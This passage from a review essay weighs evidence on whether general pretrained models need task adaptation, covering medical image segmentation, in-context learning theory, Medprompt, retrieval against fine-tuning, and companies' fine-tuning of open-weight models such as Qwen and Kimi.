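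Huang and colleagues also tried to measure the match between tasks by how far a model's features moved during fine-tuning. Gains were larger when features moved less, with correlations stronger than −0.8, but the evidence is weak because each correlation rests on five tasks. The paper also describes ProFound's feature-producing layers as frozen during fine-tuning, so their features should not have moved at all.

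The savings in training time are easier to interpret. Fine-tuning the two models took 31% to 72% of the computing time needed to train from scratch. Even on the grading task, where ProFound gained almost no accuracy, fine-tuning took 9.9 hours on a graphics processor instead of 13.8.

### A broadly pretrained model at a new hospital

In *Medical Image Segmentation*, Kutlusan and Li (2026) compared a broadly pretrained model with models trained directly on the task. The pretrained model was the smallest version of DINOv2, which had never trained on medical images. They adapted it to outline polyps in colonoscopy images, tumours in breast ultrasound and lesions in photographs of skin. The other models were two versions of U-Net, the standard network for this kind of work, trained from scratch on the same images. The training sets had 1,305 colonoscopy images, 479 breast ultrasound images and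 2,075 skin photographs.

On new images from the same source as the training data, the adapted DINOv2 was no more accurate than the U-Nets when both had the full training set. The U-Nets drew more precise boundaries, and DINOv2 missed small lesions more often. DINOv2 outperformed the U-Nets on all eight test sets of images from other sources. Its advantage also grew with less training data, most clearly for polyps.

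The eight test sets are not fully independent. Kutlusan and Li found that all the images in one polyp set also appear in another, and two of the skin sets come from the same archive as the training images. Still, the difference went in the same direction on all eight sets, and the U-Nets had the benefit of stronger augmentation, meaning they trained on more heavily altered copies of each image.

Standard benchmarks usually draw their training and test data from the same collection, which helps explain why direct training did so well for Xu and colleagues. The U-Nets also kept up on such benchmarks. A network trained only on one hospital's scans can rely on quirks of that hospital's scanner, and testing it on more scans from the same machine won't reveal this. A model already trained on millions of varied images should depend less on such quirks. Broad pretraining may therefore add little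 to a benchmark score but still help a good deal when the model is used at another hospital.

DINOv2 needed only a little adaptation to reach these results. Kutlusan and Li compared seven versions, from one with a frozen network and only 385 trainable parameters to one that trained all 22.1 million. For polyps and breast tumours, most of the improvement over the frozen network came from training just its bias terms, the constants that each layer adds to its output. LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additions to them, matched or beat full fine-tuning on all five polyp test sets with 2.7% of the parameters.

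In Kutlusan and Li's experiments, how much of a model needed adapting depended on the type of image, and the same types needed more adaptation with both LoRA and bias training. They therefore recommend choosing the amount by testing on the target domain. Some other researchers have found that the amount depends mainly on the number of training images, which a developer knows in advance.

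## Adaptation by prompt, retrieval and training in deployed systems

Every adaptation that Kutlusan and Li tested trained at least some parameters. The strongest current form of the claim rests on prompting, which trains none. A supporter can admit that a general model lacks information about which hospital it is used in and how that hospital abbreviates its diagnoses, but argue that the hospital only has to put this information in the prompt, add some worked examples and let the model look things up, without changing its weights. This lookup is usually done by *retrieval*, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds the most relevant ones to the prompt.

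### How examples narrow a broad model

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) offers a theory of how a few examples can change a model's answers while its weights stay fixed. The researchers assume that every pretraining document follows a hidden "concept". A short biography, for instance, usually gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer the concept from the text so far, and it does the same with a prompt. After sentences that give the nationalities of Albert Einstein and Mahatma Gandhi, GPT-3's most probable continuation of "Marie Curie was" is "Polish".

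Each example in the prompt makes some concepts more probable and others less, just as nearby words can show whether "MI" means Michigan or a heart attack. The model's answer is an average over the concepts, weighted by those probabilities. Suppose the pretraining data contain two bookkeeping conventions. Under the common one, companies charge 20% of software invoices to "equipment", and under the rare one they charge 80%. The common convention starts out 1,000 times as probable as the rare one, so the model gives "equipment" a probability of about 20%. Each example of a software invoice charged to "equipment" is four times as likely under the rare convention, so it multiplies that convention's odds by four. After five such examples, the two conventions are about equally probable, and the probability of "equipment" is about 50%. After ten, the rare convention is about 1,000 times as probable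 as the common one, and the probability of "equipment" is about 80%, the same as for a model trained on the rare convention alone.

Real prompts are messier because a string of examples doesn't read like ordinary text. In a real biography, another person's name rarely follows a nationality, so each join between examples gives the model some misleading evidence. Xie and colleagues prove that the model's predictions still become the best possible as the number of examples grows, provided the evidence within each example outweighs the misleading evidence at the joins.

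The proof also assumes that the model fits its pretraining data perfectly and that those data included the target concept. If a convention has a prior probability of zero, multiplying its odds by four leaves them at zero. Xie and colleagues tested this with small models trained on artificial text from five concepts. More examples in the prompt improved accuracy on those five concepts, but in-context learning failed on five new ones. It also failed when the pretraining text contained every possible pair of neighbouring tokens in random order, so exposure to all the pairs was not enough.

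Large language models are probably less restricted than this, because they can combine familiar parts. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model might handle an unseen concept by applying operations it already knows, such as copying, to new content. For example, a company's bookkeeping rule "charge software to account 6420" may not appear on the web, but it is an ordinary instruction. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) also covers later Bayesian accounts with weaker assumptions.

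### Medprompt and what followed

The best-known case for prompting over specialist training came from medicine. Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, compared GPT-4 with Med-PaLM 2, a version of Google's PaLM 2 fine-tuned for medicine. In their method, Medprompt, GPT-4 first writes out its reasoning for each question in a benchmark's training set, and the software stores only the questions that GPT-4 answered correctly. For each new question, the software finds the five most similar stored questions and adds them to the prompt with their reasoning. It repeats this five times with the answer options in a different order and takes a majority vote.

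A year later, Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024), in *From Medprompt to o1*, tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. They gave it only the questions:

| Benchmark | GPT-4, five examples | Med-PaLM 2 | GPT-4 with Medprompt | o1-preview, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US licensing-style questions (MedQA) | 81.4% | 86.5% | 90.2% | 96.0% |
| Indian entrance-exam questions (MedMCQA) | 72.4% | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.9% |
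| Anatomy | 80.0% | 84.4% | 89.6% | 93.3% |
| Clinical knowledge | 86.4% | 88.7% | 95.8% | 93.6% |

Medprompt raised GPT-4's MedQA score by almost 9 points, putting it above the specialist model's. Having GPT-4 write out its reasoning contributed most, about 3.4 points, while choosing similar examples and voting across several answers added about 2.2 each. Accuracy was slightly higher on questions the team had set aside until the end, so the gain doesn't seem to come from tuning the prompt to the test.

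The comparison between Medprompt and Med-PaLM 2 doesn't separate the effect of prompting from that of fine-tuning, because the two systems started from different general models and nobody in the study fine-tuned GPT-4. Both systems also used labelled questions from the target benchmarks, Med-PaLM 2 for fine-tuning and Medprompt in its prompts. Medprompt's developers regarded fine-tuning as a possible complement to prompting and recommended further work on both.

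The o1-preview results are better evidence that a general model can do without adaptation. The model's prompt contained no examples from the target, and adding five lowered its score on MedQA. Running it several times and voting on the answers still helped, but that needs no medical data. Memorised questions can't easily explain the results, since o1-preview scored 98.2% on a Japanese licensing exam held after its training data ended. GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt scored 92.7% on the same exam.

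These exams mostly test published medical knowledge, which broad pretraining covers well. On Medmarks, which covers a wider range of tasks, medical versions still beat the general models they were built from in four out of five cases.

### Retrieval and fine-tuning on the same model

A fairer test holds the model and task fixed. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026) includes one on seven tasks that depend on a person's habits, such as predicting which tag a user would give a film. The researchers tried the model with a plain prompt, with that user's four most relevant past records in the prompt, and after fine-tuning on other users' records. They also combined the two. The table gives accuracy on the four classification tasks:

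| Task | Plain prompt | With retrieval | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two papers a scholar cited | 50.0% | 54.9% | 53.6% | 71.6% |
| Film tags | 13.6% | 27.8% | 46.8% | 54.7% |
| News categories | 25.6% | 54.2% | 64.6% | 74.1% |
| Product ratings | 43.7% | 64.8% | 71.2% | 78.4% |

Fine-tuning beat retrieval on six of the seven tasks, and combining them worked best on all seven. On the citation task, the plain prompt did no better than chance. Fine-tuning and retrieval each helped little alone but together added more than 21 points. The scholar's own papers are the only useful clue in that task, so fine-tuning on other people's records probably taught the model how to use such papers, and retrieval then supplied the right ones.

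The test favours fine-tuning because the fine-tuned model was trained on data from many users, while the prompt contained four records from a single user. A prompt with more examples, or with examples from other people, might have narrowed the gap. The model also has only 3 billion parameters, and larger models usually follow instructions better.

Training a second set of added weights on each user's own history then raised film-tagging accuracy from 36.1% to 48.8% across all queries. The average user gained only 3 points; the overall gain was larger because a few people with long histories accounted for most of the queries. The eight users with at least 100 records gained 17 points on average. Training on somebody else's history added only about 1 point, so most of the improvement came from learning the user's own habits. For news categories, the personal weights added less than a point.

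*A Small Model Asks Better* (2026) compares prompting and fine-tuning for deciding whether a question to a search assistant is ambiguous and what clarification to ask for. A small model from IBM's Granite family had an F1 score of 56.8% with a prompt and 89.7% after fine-tuning. With a prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol, a far more capable general model from OpenAI, was about as precise as the fine-tuned model but missed many more of the plausible meanings. When the assistant had to judge a question before retrieving any documents, GPT-5.6 Sol's clarifications were about as good as the fine-tuned model's, but it asked for clarification too often.

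When to ask is partly a matter of convention, and the fine-tuned model was trained on examples of the test's convention. A developer could describe some of that convention in a prompt. Still, that much smaller model did better after modest training, which counts against the idea that a strong general model needs only an instruction.

Developers who add retrieval often do more training as well. *Self-Augmenting Retrieval for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that, with the retrieval method unchanged, fine-tuning raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 32% to 44% on 500 questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The model could already read the retrieved text but used it better after training. Developers can also train the search component. *A Comparison of Independent and Joint Fine-tuning Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Lawton, Samuel and colleagues,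 2025) found that several ways of tuning both this component and the model that writes the answers gave about equal improvements but required very different amounts of computation.

### When a prompt needs many examples

Prompting compares best with fine-tuning when examples are scarce. In one experiment in *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025), three examples in a prompt matched fine-tuning on 5,000, but with more data the fine-tuned model kept improving while the prompted one got worse. In *The Few-shot Dilemma* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B prompted with 10 to 20 well-chosen examples classified software requirements 1% better than a fine-tuned version of BERT, though BERT is a much smaller and older model.

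Fine-grained tasks need more examples because every class needs some. Five examples for each of 200 bird species would make 1,000. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of how to detect illicit advertising, found that 16 to 32 examples were usually enough for tasks with two classes. With more classes, the best models' accuracy was still rising almost linearly at 128 examples, the largest number tested.

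Smaller models often can't make use of so many examples. *AdapShot* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 76% with 256 examples to 73% with 512, and that the model ran out of memory at 1,024. Larger models do better. In *The Few-shot Dilemma*, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 stayed level or improved as examples were added to the prompt, so this objection to prompting may weaken as general models improve.

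Training can also improve a model's ability to learn from a prompt. *MachineLearningLM* (2025) describes continued pretraining that teaches Qwen2.5-7B to learn from long lists of examples. After this training, the model's accuracy rose steadily as the number of examples grew from 8 to 1,024. On tabular data from finance, physics, biology and healthcare, it beat GPT-5-mini by about 15% on average. The training was not specific to any of those fields, so the result supports the hope that one round of general training could replace many separate adaptations.

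### Is a prompt a form of adaptation?

*Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting* (2026) treats prompting as a form of adaptation, as do Bommasani and colleagues. Medprompt needed questions with correct answers, and the smartphone model needed each user's records. Collecting such target data is often the expensive part of adapting a model. Systems that depend on it are evidence that the weights can stay fixed, but not that broad pretraining was enough.

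A model needs some target data when the right answer depends on private conventions, such as a hospital's billing codes. *Context Matters* (2026), a blog post on Northeastern University's website, gives the example of a company's invoices, where the model needs the company's own code for each seller and its rule for dividing lawn-mowing costs among its properties.

Successful prompting therefore supports the claim that a general model needs no further training on target data. It also weakens the case for building specialist models, since a company can switch to a better general model and keep its documents and examples. It has little bearing on alignment methods for vision models. To support the broadest claim, that no adaptation is necessary, a model must perform as well with only a plain instruction as it does with target data. The o1-preview results on medical exams come close to meeting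 this standard, but the results on film tags do not.

### What companies build

Figures on how many organisations fine-tune models are scarce. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* reports that 39% of the fine-tuned models created on Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models, in the first half of 2025 started from Alibaba's Qwen family. This shows which models people like to adapt, but not how many of the adapted models went into use or worked better than the original model with a good prompt.

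An American investigation examined the use of Chinese *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download and modify, at Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. In November 2026, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) concluded that American companies were adopting these models because they were "inexpensive, customizable, and competitive" with leading American systems. The chairmen were mainly concerned about national security. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists customer assistance, coding and taking inventory among the three companies' uses.

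Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) adds that the summarising model is fine-tuned. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It told US lawmakers that replacing one could take six months, but that it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. This suggests that most of its uses depended little on training a particular model, although a company can sometimes quickly repeat the same fine-tuning on a new one.

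Cursor is the best-documented case. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) explains how the company built a coding model from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The team first continued pretraining Kimi K2.5 on a large dataset of mostly code. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts programming tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns high scores. The model attempted these tasks in the same software as the finished product, with equivalent tools.

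Broad pretraining data contain a lot of code, so this is a refinement to a narrower range of familiar inputs. Programmers' requests to Cursor differ from public coding tests. In the company's own benchmark, which it drew from its engineers' work, the median request is 390 characters and the median solution changes 181 lines. In two standard public benchmarks, the median descriptions are at least three times as long, but the median solutions change only 7 to 10 lines.

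The team also ran a smaller experiment on a Qwen model that already specialised in code. They gave it three different amounts of continued pretraining, followed by identical reinforcement learning. The versions with lower loss after pretraining earned higher rewards after reinforcement learning. Three versions of one model are a small sample, and Cursor has a commercial interest in the result. The experiment is still more informative than the company's decision to adapt Kimi, because it measures the effect of varying the amount of training.

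### Cost, speed and privacy

A company may have reasons to adapt a model even when a general model could do the job without adaptation. Airbnb also uses OpenAI's newest models in its customer-service agent, but its chief executive, Brian Chesky, told The Information that "faster and cheaper models" suit many of the queries better. Fortune (2026) reported in July that a million tokens of output cost $50 from Anthropic's Fable model and about $0.87 from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. If each of 80,000 daily exchanges took 500 tokens of output, the bill would be $2,000 a day at the first price and about $35 at the second. Airbnb runs Qwen on rented servers and doesn't pay either price, but a difference that large can justify adapting a cheaper model.

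In distillation, a developer has a large model answer many questions from the target domain and trains a small model to copy the answers. *Context Matters* describes the aim as lower cost and faster replies, not better quality. The method works only if the large model already does the task well, so a company's use of it is, if anything, evidence that a general model can manage without specialist training.

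Accuracy and cost are often hard to separate. Cursor's researchers wanted a model that wrote better code, but they also wanted it to be cheaper to run than the leading general models. During reinforcement learning they penalised long solutions so that the model would finish easy tasks quickly. Its final benchmark scores reflect the aims of both better code and lower cost.

A company's decision to adapt a model can show that it expected adaptation to be worth the money under its own constraints, but not how the best general model would have performed with a good prompt. A company that only writes prompts may lack labelled data or the staff to train a model, so its choice doesn't prove that training would be useless.

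Privacy can limit a phone user to small models, as it can a hospital that keeps its records on its own computers. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* trained personal film-tagging weights for 100 people on the phone, taking a median of three minutes per person. Accuracy across all queries rose by 12.0 points, almost as much as the 12.7 points from training on a server. Training on a longer history of 405 records took 1.74 hours on battery power and used 47% of a full charge.
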